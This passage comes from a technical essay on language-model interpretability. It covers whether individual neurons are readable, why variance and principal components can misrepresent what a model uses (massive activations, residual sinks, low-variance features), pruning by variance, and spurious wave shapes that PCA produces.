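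Olshausen and Field then learned 192 patterns for patches of 16 by 16 pixels. For each patch, they looked for coefficients that were mostly near zero but still gave a small squared error. They then adjusted the patterns to reduce the remaining error, and repeated both steps over many patches. The resulting patterns were short edges, each at a particular place and angle. They resembled the patterns of light that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to, a similarity that Barez and colleagues call surprising.

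A patch of this size has 256 pixels, so the 192 patterns did not outnumber the dimensions. The edges appeared because the method rewarded sparse coefficients. In 1997, Olshausen and Field published a version with an overcomplete dictionary, which has more patterns than dimensions. For images, measurements of real cells gave an independent reason to prefer the edges. Researchers have no comparable record of a language model's correct features, so they have to rely on tests of description and use.

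### The dispute over neurons

Sparse dictionaries became popular in language model research partly because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. A *neuron* here is one hidden unit of an MLP. It computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition to explain why one neuron might respond to several unrelated things, but several 2026 studies dispute how well superposition describes real models.

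Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the neurons by estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and replaced all other neurons' values with averages. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, about as many as with SAE features. Neurons had seemed much worse than SAE features partly because earlier measurements used the coordinates of the MLP's output, and reproducing the preference takes about 100 times as many of those.

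The same paper traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing the strength of one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on more than half of 50 such questions. But people still had to do much of the interpretation. For the Dallas question, an automatic search found 257 influential neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions.

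The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, including Cammarata himself, misread the original evidence for superposition. In one famous example from an image model, a car feature spread into dog neurons, supposedly so that later layers could read it back out. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

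*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer has many small MLPs and sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron they studied. From the description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and using its token-by-token predictions of strong activations could repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The 73% is stronger evidence than the 95% because it concerns the neuron's effect on the model, whereas the 95% came from a comparison with random text, where even a vague description such as "legal writing" could do well. Tigges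 and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it makes the same contribution in texts that seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result doesn't rule out a neuron adding one concept in one text and a different concept in another. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. In a companion post on safety applications, neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but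 they usually detected harmful text less accurately than trained classifiers.

Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied to the sparsity measurements in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The reply measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply also notes that Goodfire left untouched one MLP that is active on every token. If that MLP is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 8%. An explanation of a single prediction could still involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, although these results don't show that the neurons are unreadable.

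### Why readable neurons would not vindicate principal components

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, principal components would not. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, all writing to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Across the model's 32 layers, there are 112 neurons for every dimension. If each neuron wrote a different concept, the residual stream would contain far more features than the 4,096 components PCA can produce.

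Linsefors (2026) proposes a similar division in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects features to be compressed into almost perpendicular directions in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, the Goodfire and Anthropic results could hold for neurons while superposition remained a problem for PCA, which researchers usually apply to the residual stream.

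One could instead run PCA on the neuron activations, which have one perpendicular coordinate per neuron. But neurons are often correlated, and PCA would turn two neurons with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 into the components "sum" and "difference", as it did with German and Berlin. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons are readable because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. In the simplest case, this function sets negative values to zero, so it turns the inputs $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If it were applied along the two diagonals, it would leave the same inputs unchanged. The neuron axes are therefore part of the network's computation, which PCA doesn't take into account because it chooses its axes from the covariance alone.

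There is some evidence for PCA from image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components of activations gave more complete and more interpretable explanations of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, than its neurons did. But AlexNet may be unrepresentative. Cammarata found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, another early image model, but found that 99–100% were readable after retraining the model with later improvements to the architecture. The AlexNet result shows that mixing neurons can sometimes help, but not that PCA finds the right mixtures in a language model.

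### Training features to be nearly orthogonal

Researchers have also tried to make SAE features more nearly orthogonal. OrtSAE, a method from 2025, penalises high cosine similarity between the directions in an SAE's dictionary. *MetaSAEs* (2026) notes that OrtSAE treats all pairs of features alike, whatever they mean. *C²R* (2026) warns that a uniform penalty could destroy rare features, and proposes a penalty that depends on how strongly the features activate. If "contract" and "lease" have similar directions in the model, pushing them apart makes the dictionary less accurate.

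In February 2026 Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to avoid this conflict by changing the language model as well. They started with an SAE of 65,536 directions for Gemma 2 2B and trained it further with the loss

$$\frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|}{\|x\|} + \lambda \sum_{j < k} (f_j^\top f_k)^2,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of the activation $x$, the $f_j$ are the dictionary's directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen directions at each step. They then froze the dictionary, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of the model's 26 layers, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical problems. Everything that passed this layer had to go through the SAE, with only 20 features active per token.

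To test the result, Miller and colleagues found features for 12 male first names and swapped them while the model solved word problems, aiming to change the name without changing the rest of the solution. Over 3,960 swaps, the new name appeared about 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without any. In another example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with a feature for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman but still reached the correct answer of 624. Accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, did not differ significantly between the penalties.

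Other measures improved less. With the strongest penalty, the solutions after a swap kept slightly more of the original wording than without a penalty (0.773 against 0.763 on a scale from 0 to 1), but with two weaker penalties they kept less. The main drawback is that the method changes the model, so its results are evidence about a fine-tuned version of Gemma, mainly on one kind of task, and not about how the original model represents names. The baseline with no penalty also had an SAE inserted, so the comparison does not measure any loss in performance from the insertion. Swapping names is also an easy test of whether the rest of the reasoning survives, because changing a name does not affect the arithmetic.

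The features were also only nearly orthogonal, because 65,536 directions cannot all be orthogonal in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. The typical cosine between two of them cannot be below about 0.02. These small overlaps add up. When one feature's strength rises by 1, the squared changes in the activation's dot products with all the other directions sum to at least 27 on average. An SAE can discard most of these changes because it keeps only the few largest strengths, but PCA has no such step. Without the penalty, the features were even less orthogonal, so Miller and colleagues concluded that features do not tend towards orthogonality on their own.

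## Whether variance measures what the model uses

The leading principal components of a model's activations are not necessarily its main features, because high variance does not reliably indicate importance. In trained networks, some directions have huge variance but contain almost no information about the text, and others have very little variance but strongly affect the output.

### Massive activations

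In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values at least a thousand times larger than usual at one or two tokens, most often the first. These *massive activations* are why PC1 holds 97% of the variance in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that they appear abruptly. In Qwen3-4B, the MLP of layer 7 enlarges the first token's activation hundreds of times, and the residual stream carries the result to later layers. The activation there points in nearly the same direction for every input, even though Qwen3-4B has no special start token and its first token can be any word.

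Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token must dominate the spectrum. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the activations $x_0, x_1, \dots$ of the tokens in a text, where $x_0$ is the first token, and let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$. Define

$$M = \|x_0\|^2, \qquad R = \sum_{i \neq 0} \|x_i\|^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i.$$

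$M$ is the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$ is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The alignment $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of $R$ that lies along $x_0$. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of $X$ then satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

The proof uses the fact that $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of squared scores that any single direction can have, with scores measured from zero rather than from the mean. In the direction of $x_0$, the first token contributes $M$ to this sum and the other tokens contribute $\alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$.

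Suppose one of 1,000 tokens has an activation with norm 1,000 and the others have activations with norm 1. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 999. Even if all the other activations are perpendicular to the large one, so that $\alpha = 0$, a single direction accounts for 99.9% of the total squared norm of 1,000,999. The other 999 tokens, which may contain nearly all the information about the text, account for the remaining 0.1%.

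Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues summarise the spectrum by its entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the $j$th squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The entropy is zero if one direction accounts for the whole sum, and it rises as the sum is spread more evenly across directions. In six models reading school mathematics problems, it fell below 0.5 bits in the layers where the first token's norm jumped. To test the cause, they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The entropy then stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Some other models build up their massive activations in several stages, and their entropy recovered fully only when the researchers removed every stage.

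The same intervention also eliminated *attention sinks*, where a head gives the first token a large share of its attention. Normally, 85–100% of the attention heads in LLaMA3 8B do this, but after the intervention none did. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head that has nothing useful to add can put its weight on the first token, which contributes almost nothing to the head's output. PC1's direction therefore has a function, and "first token of the text" describes its scores well. But its variance mostly reflects how far one token is from all the others, so the variance is a poor guide to how much the direction contributes to understanding a sentence.

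### Large values as a volume control

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that models use very large values to rescale everything else. They describe *residual sinks*, a few fixed coordinates that are unusually large on nearly every token. Because RMSNorm divides an activation by its overall size, one large coordinate shrinks all the others.

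If an activation has 99 coordinates equal to 1 and one equal to 100, its root-mean-square size is about 10, so normalisation changes the ordinary coordinates to about 0.1 and the large one to about 10. The layer then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Qiu and colleagues found gains as small as 0.006 for coordinates with outliers, compared with an average of about 1. With these gains, the layer receives about 0.06 from the large coordinate and about 0.1 from each ordinary one, even though the large coordinate makes up 99% of the activation's squared length in the residual stream.

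Large values in the residual stream may serve to rescale a model's activations. Researchers tested this idea by training models with 2 billion parameters. When they clipped all values in the residual stream at 100, training failed, so the large values matter to an ordinary model. But when they added learned gates that could do the rescaling directly, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 430, and the final loss improved slightly, from 1.964 to 1.951. A model can thus predict text at least as well with much smaller outliers. PCA on the two models could give very different leading components, because one rescales its activations with large values and the other with gates.

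### What subtracting the mean removes

The bound on $\sigma_1^2$ concerns uncentred activations, while standard PCA first subtracts the mean. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the tokens have the value $A$ along some direction and the rest have zero. The average square along that direction is $pA^2$, and the variance after centring is $p(1-p)A^2$. In the example with one large token in 1,000, centring removes only a thousandth of that direction's average square, and PC1 still has 99.9% of the variance. If every token had the value $A$, centring would remove all of it. Centring therefore barely reduces the variance from a rare massive activation, but it removes the constant part of a residual sink.

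Centring the activations can also change which direction comes first. Suppose the activations have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 along one axis, and a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 along another. Uncentred PCA ranks the first axis higher because its average square is $3^2 + 1 = 10$, compared with 4 for the second. Centred PCA ranks the second higher because it uses only the variances. The first uncentred component is the direction that best reconstructs the raw vectors, and it may point mostly along their mean. Centred PCA describes how the tokens' activations differ from one another.

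The mean is the same for every token, so it cannot help to tell texts apart, but the model may still use it. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied this in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. A neuron in an MLP computes $w^\top x + b$ from the normalised activation $x$ and becomes active if the result is high enough. Writing $\bar{x}$ for the mean gives

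$$w^\top x + b = (w^\top \bar{x} + b) + w^\top (x - \bar{x}).$$

The first bracket is the neuron's resting level, and the last term depends on the token. In Phi-2's middle layers, almost every neuron's resting level was negative, which kept it switched off by default. This was mostly due to the mean, since $w^\top\bar{x}$ was typically about 50 times as large as the bias $b$. Centred PCA keeps only the information needed for the last term, so its scores do not show how close a neuron is to becoming active.

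Tuomi then removed the activations' component along the mean direction at layer 10, excluding the first 16 positions to keep massive activations at the start from affecting the result. The share of strongly active neurons rose about ninefold. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions) between the model's next-token distributions before and after the removal was 0.52, compared with 0.02 when Tuomi removed equally large amounts along a random direction. The intervention also removed the tokens' variation along the mean direction, but replacing this direction with the very similar mean direction of layer 18 caused almost no damage. The effect on the neurons also appeared in a Pythia and a Qwen model, though the OPT models seem not to use their mean in this way.

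These results do not mean that centring is a mistake, because PCA adds the mean back when it reconstructs an activation, and an analyst can study the mean separately. The mean also depends on the text. In Phi-2, the means for prose and code had a cosine similarity of only 0.76–0.84. When PCA is run on a mixture of the two, the difference between their means becomes part of the variance.

### SAE features that reconstruct PC1

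SAEs also learn directions that resemble PC1. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies *dense* SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, which are active on more than 10% of tokens even though SAE training favours features that are rarely active. Many of these dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature cannot have a negative strength, so the SAE needs two features to represent both positive and negative scores along one direction.

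One such pair reconstructed most of PC1 across layers, with a cosine above 0.75, and persisted across SAEs of different sizes and sparsity levels. But the pair generally had no obvious meaning and did not fit any of the other types of dense feature that Sun and colleagues identified, such as features for a token's position or part of speech. The other dense features were not closely aligned with PC1, or even with the space spanned by the first five components.

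SAE training minimises squared error, just as PCA does, so the match with PC1 is not independent support for reading it as a feature. An SAE that ignored a direction with a large share of the variance would have a large error, whether or not the direction meant anything. Sun and colleagues found that the dense features as a group reflect a property of the activations and not an accident of training. When they removed the space these features span and trained a new SAE on what was left, almost no dense features appeared. This is evidence that the model's activations vary along these directions on most tokens, but it doesn't show that each direction has a meaning.

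Some dense features affect the model only indirectly. In Gemma 2 2B, certain directions of the residual stream have almost no direct effect on the output, even though they account for a substantial part of the residual vector's length. Sun and colleagues found a pair of dense features in these directions whose strength closely tracked the uncertainty of the model's prediction. Removing the pair made the predictions more certain, but the effect was considerably smaller when they held RMSNorm's scaling fixed. The pair therefore works partly by changing how much RMSNorm scales the rest of the residual stream, as do the outliers that Qiu and colleagues describe. This effect can't be seen from the tokens the features promote, so judging them by those tokens alone would make them look useless.

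### Features with little variance

The opposite failure is easiest to demonstrate in a network whose features are known. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two independent properties of a list of 32 binary numbers. The easy property was the value of one number, and the hard one was whether four others had an odd sum. The networks learned both perfectly and computed each answer with a linear readout from the same final hidden layer, so the two features had equivalent roles there.

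*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. On a plot of PC1 and PC2, the inputs formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature had no visible influence. A researcher who had only this plot could easily conclude that the network computed only the easy feature.

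A difference in variance need not affect the output, because the weights of the next layer can compensate for it. A signal that moves by ±1 and has a weight of 3 changes the output as much as one that moves by ±0.3 and has a weight of 10, but the first has about 11 times as much variance. Lampinen and colleagues found support for this explanation by shifting the activations along the direction that separates the two values of one feature. A large enough shift could reverse the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a much smaller shift than the easy one.

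Part of the difference in variance came from the order of learning. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

The rest of the gap arose mostly because a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These methods have different intermediate steps. If a network mixes them, the variance is spread over several directions, many of which do not track the final answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much variance all 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs explained together. By this measure, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first. This check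 is hard to run on a language model because it requires knowing in advance which inputs a feature depends on.

Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks got both right. The researchers suggest that rare features are in effect learned later, but part of the gap follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature shifts the activations by a fixed amount and is present in a fraction $p$ of the examples, the variance it produces is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1.

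The bias towards easy features was common but not universal. In small transformers trained on letter sequences, simpler features accounted for more variance near the output, and so did features the models had to output earlier. But in some image networks, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Because the pattern is not consistent across architectures, there is no standard correction for converting variance into importance. The networks were also small and trained on artificial tasks, so the ratio of 50% to 5% is weak evidence of the size of the gap in a language model.

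### Concepts with little variance in Claude

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides more direct evidence from Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, its method computes a direction that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The researchers then approximate an activation with a weighted sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. This part of the activation, called its *J-space* component, accounted for no more than 10% of the variance at any layer.

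To test what the J-space part of an activation does, researchers recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for various concepts and split each concept's vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and tried to swap its choice for another before it answered. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders, rescaled to the same size.

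The J-space directions are defined by their effect on tokens, so they should do well at changing which word the model says. The remaining 93% of the variance may have effects that this test doesn't measure. The J-space is not a subspace, because its directions outnumber the dimensions, so its low share of variance does not mean that it coincides with the late principal components. Still, a researcher who kept only what best reconstructed these concept vectors could discard the part that the model mostly relied on to name the concept.

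### What unsupervised methods find first

An earlier dispute was about methods that look for truth in a model's activations without labels. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues turned each question into two statements with opposite answers and looked for a direction that separated them consistently. One version of the method used PC1 of the differences between the two activations. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added either "banana" or "shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The methods then tended to separate the prompts by the added word rather than by whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent, which may not be the one the researcher wants.

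In principle, a system could compute with information that has no visible structure. *Representation biases* gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple version hides each bit by adding a secret random bit and keeping only whether the sum is odd or even. Adding two hidden bits in the same way gives a hidden version of their sum. To anyone without the secret bits, the stored values look like coin tosses, so every direction has the same variance and PCA finds no structure. Full schemes can carry out any algebraic calculation, but they are slow. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such practical drawbacks may push trained networks towards simpler representations, so the example shows what is possible but is unlikely to describe a language model.

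Ignoring variance altogether would also be wrong. The network with an easy and a hard feature has only two outputs, so only two dimensions of its final hidden layer affect its answers. Treating every direction as equally important would give variation in the other dimensions the same weight as the two features.

### Dropping tokens and normalising lengths

The simplest way to deal with massive activations is to leave out the first token, which works in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly helps in Qwen-2.5-7B. It also doesn't remove residual sinks, which affect nearly every token. Qiu and colleagues found residual sinks but no massive activations in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model.

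Another option is to divide each activation by its length before running PCA, as ICA Lens did before fitting its components. In the example with 1,000 tokens, the large token then counts as much as any other, so its share falls from 99.9% to 0.1%. This is sensible because RMSNorm does much the same. It works less well for a coordinate that is large on every token, because that coordinate still makes up most of each normalised vector. Centring can then remove its constant part, but the other coordinates remain compressed. It may be better to run PCA on the input each layer receives, after RMSNorm and the learned gains, although different layers then have different principal components.

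These corrections limit the influence of unusual tokens and coordinates, but they still rank directions by variance, so none of them would have revealed the hard feature in the small networks.

### Weighting directions by their effect

One can instead rank directions by how much they change the next layer's output. Suppose two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged. PCA ranks the first coordinate higher because it has 99% of the variance. But the corresponding outputs have variances of $0.01^2 \times 100 = 0.01$ and $1^2 \times 1 = 1$, so the second coordinate accounts for 99% of the output variance.

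Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned this idea into a method. They run PCA, discard directions with almost no variance, and whiten the rest. They then compute the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives that describes how each output of the next layer responds to a small change in each input. For a direction $v$ in the whitened space, its average squared effect is

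$$E\,\|J v\|^2,$$

and the method chooses perpendicular axes that successively maximise this quantity. It starts from the last layer and works backwards, so that each layer's axes depend on those already chosen for the next one.

The method did well on small models. In transformers that add numbers modulo 113, the middle-layer principal components included about 14 directions, counted over five training runs, that seemed irrelevant to the output. The new basis had 3 such directions. In a simple image classifier, the method captured the difference between animals and vehicles in a single direction, while PCA spread it over several components. In the final layer, this direction ranked a random animal and a random vehicle correctly 93% of the time, almost as often as the full model.

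On GPT-2 Small, however, the new axes were no more interpretable than principal components. The first four tracked a token's position in the text, as principal components also did, and most of the others sampled at random had no clear meaning. The new axes interacted slightly more sparsely than principal components, but the results were noisy, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form does not work for large language models.

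A likely reason is that the method, like PCA, returns at most one axis per dimension, so it cannot separate features in superposition. The J-space method also uses derivatives, but its directions do produce readable words in Claude. It starts from the tokens the model can produce and allows as many directions as there are tokens.

### Pruning by variance

The best evidence in favour of variance comes from compression. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) relies on the fact that rotating the residual stream does not affect RMSNorm's scaling. The method moves the learned gains into the neighbouring weights, then rotates the residual stream onto its principal axes and adjusts the weights to match, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. It then deletes the coordinates with the least variance, along with the corresponding rows and columns of the weight matrices. With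 up to 25% of their parameters removed, Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their performance on standard tasks, and Phi-2 kept 90%.

The method does much worse on some newer or smaller models. *IrekoGPT* (Moriello, Buzzega and colleagues, October 2026) measured the method's effect on *perplexity*, the number of equally likely tokens that would match the model's average uncertainty.

| Model | Original | 10% of width removed | 25% of width removed |
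|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.93 | 7.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 8.05 | 13.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.75 | 12.69 | 19.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.71 | 18.51 | 21.53 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so removing 10% of the width raises the loss by about 5% in Llama-2-7B and 14% in Llama-3.1-8B. Both models have 4,096 dimensions. If variance falls with rank as a power law with exponent 1.2, the last tenth of the components would hold only about 0.4% of the variance at each layer. Both cuts would then cause equally small reconstruction errors, but the percentage increase in loss is about three times as large in Llama-3.1-8B.

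Some of this damage occurs because the cuts at successive layers add up and later weights receive inputs they were not trained for, rather than because information is lost. Moriello and colleagues adjusted one set of weights in each layer to bring its outputs closer to the original ones. With 30% of the width removed, this reduced the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B from 23.31 to 20.41. However, they computed the principal components on text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on it too. Directions that matter mainly for code or another language would have had little variance in this sample, so removing them would hardly have affected the measured perplexity.

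### Rare functions and average loss

A model can completely lose a rare function while its average loss barely rises. Suppose a direction matters for only one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5. The correct token then becomes about 150 times less likely, but the average loss rises by only 0.0005. Perplexity, the usual measure, would go from 6.24 to about 6.243. Pruning by variance would tend to remove such a direction because it is rarely active.

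Removing part of a model's activations also does uneven damage in practice. When Tuomi removed the mean direction at layer 16 of Phi-2, the loss rose by 0.94 at positions where the model had been uncertain and by only 0.04 where it had been confident. When researchers suppressed Claude's J-space, a small part of its activations, it could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. A test of fluency alone could have suggested that the J-space was dispensable.

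## Curves and waves that principal components produce

Activations plotted on two principal components sometimes form a circle, an arch or a wave. In a few cases, experiments show that the shape reflects how the model organises a concept. But PCA also produces these shapes from random data when points close together in time, space or text tend to have similar values.

### Waves from symmetry

Take $P$ evenly spaced positions on a ring, and suppose the covariance between two positions depends only on the number of steps $r$ between them. Call it $c(r)$, with $c(-r) = c(r)$. To check whether a cosine wave with $m$ cycles around the ring is an eigenvector, multiply it by the covariance matrix. At position $i$ this gives

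$$\sum_r c(r)\cos\frac{2\pi m(i+r)}{P} = \cos\frac{2\pi m i}{P}\sum_r c(r)\cos\frac{2\pi m r}{P} - \sin\frac{2\pi m i}{P}\sum_r c(r)\sin\frac{2\pi m r}{P}.$$

The last sum is zero because the terms for $r$ and $-r$ cancel. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

$$\lambda_m = \sum_r c(r)\cos\frac{2\pi m r}{P},$$

so the wave is an eigenvector. The same steps give the same eigenvalue for the sine wave with $m$ cycles. The eigenvectors therefore come in pairs with equal eigenvalues, apart from the constant one ($m = 0$) and, if $P$ is even, the one that alternates between +1 and −1. The function $c(r)$ affects only the eigenvalues, so rings with very different data have the same waves as eigenvectors. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar link to Fourier waves for physical systems on a regular lattice.

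In plots of language model activations, the positions on the ring are usually data points, not coordinates. Suppose we have an average activation vector for each day of the week. After centring, the 7 × 7 matrix of dot products between these vectors has the same nonzero eigenvalues as their covariance matrix, up to a constant factor, and its eigenvectors are proportional to the days' scores on the components. Suppose also that, before centring, each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the vectors of the two neighbouring days and 0 with the rest. PC1 and PC2 then hold 65% of the variance and place the days on a circle in calendar order. PC3 and PC4 hold another 31% and place them on a second circle, in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Both circles arise because neighbouring days have similar vectors, so an analyst need not look for a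 separate meaning in the second order.

### Random walks

The *Wiener process* is the limit of a random walk with ever smaller and more frequent steps. Its values at times $s$ and $t$ share all the steps up to the earlier time, so their covariance is $\min(s,t)$. On the interval from 0 to 1, an eigenfunction must satisfy

$$\int_0^1 \min(s,t)\,e(t)\,dt = \lambda\,e(s).$$

Differentiating twice gives $\lambda e'' = -e$, with $e(0) = 0$ and $e'(1) = 0$. The solutions are

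$$e_k(t) = \sqrt{2}\,\sin\big((k-\tfrac12)\pi t\big), \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{1}{(k-\frac12)^2\pi^2}.$$

The first of these sine waves holds 81% of the variance, although nothing in the process oscillates.

A random walk in many dimensions amounts to many independent draws of this process, one for each coordinate. PCA also subtracts each coordinate's average over the walk, which turns the sines into cosines. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that in a long walk of $n$ steps, with many more dimensions than steps, the score on component $k$ at step $t$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. The component's share of the variance is

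$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2},$$

or 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the plot of PC1 against PC2 is a parabola. Other pairs of components give *Lissajous curves*, the looping figures that two oscillations at right angles trace out. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared such walks with the training of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters. In the middle of training, the path of its parameters looked much like a random walk on the leading components, although PC1 held more variance than it would in a random walk, which suggests a steady drift in one direction. Earlier researchers had noticed that the first two components hold most of the variance in training paths, but they hold 76% even in a pure random walk, so this is little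 evidence that training explores only a few directions. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) similarly warns that a turn in a PC1–PC2 plot of a transformer's training need not mark a real change, and advises checking it against independent information.

Principal components of the activations from a single long document may also show waves over token position, even if the content never repeats, because activations at neighbouring tokens tend to be similar.

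### Phantom oscillations

In 2023 the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn named such waves "phantom oscillations". In a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, point out that they arise both from smoothness and from small shifts between signals. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) works out the effect of shifts for brain recordings that pool neurons from separate sessions. Suppose every neuron $i$ follows the same signal $z(t)$ with strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

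$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i \tau_i z'(t).$$

The second term adds a component that follows the slope of the signal. If the signal is a single bump, the slope is first positive and then negative, so the extra component looks like one cycle of a wave.

In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance, according to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024). The paper plots the vectors that a network trained on nuclear physics data learned for different numbers of protons. The first two components separated even numbers from odd ones. Alternating between even and odd is the highest frequency possible on whole numbers, and smoothness alone would put it in the last component, so this plot probably shows real structure.

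### Waves in genetic maps

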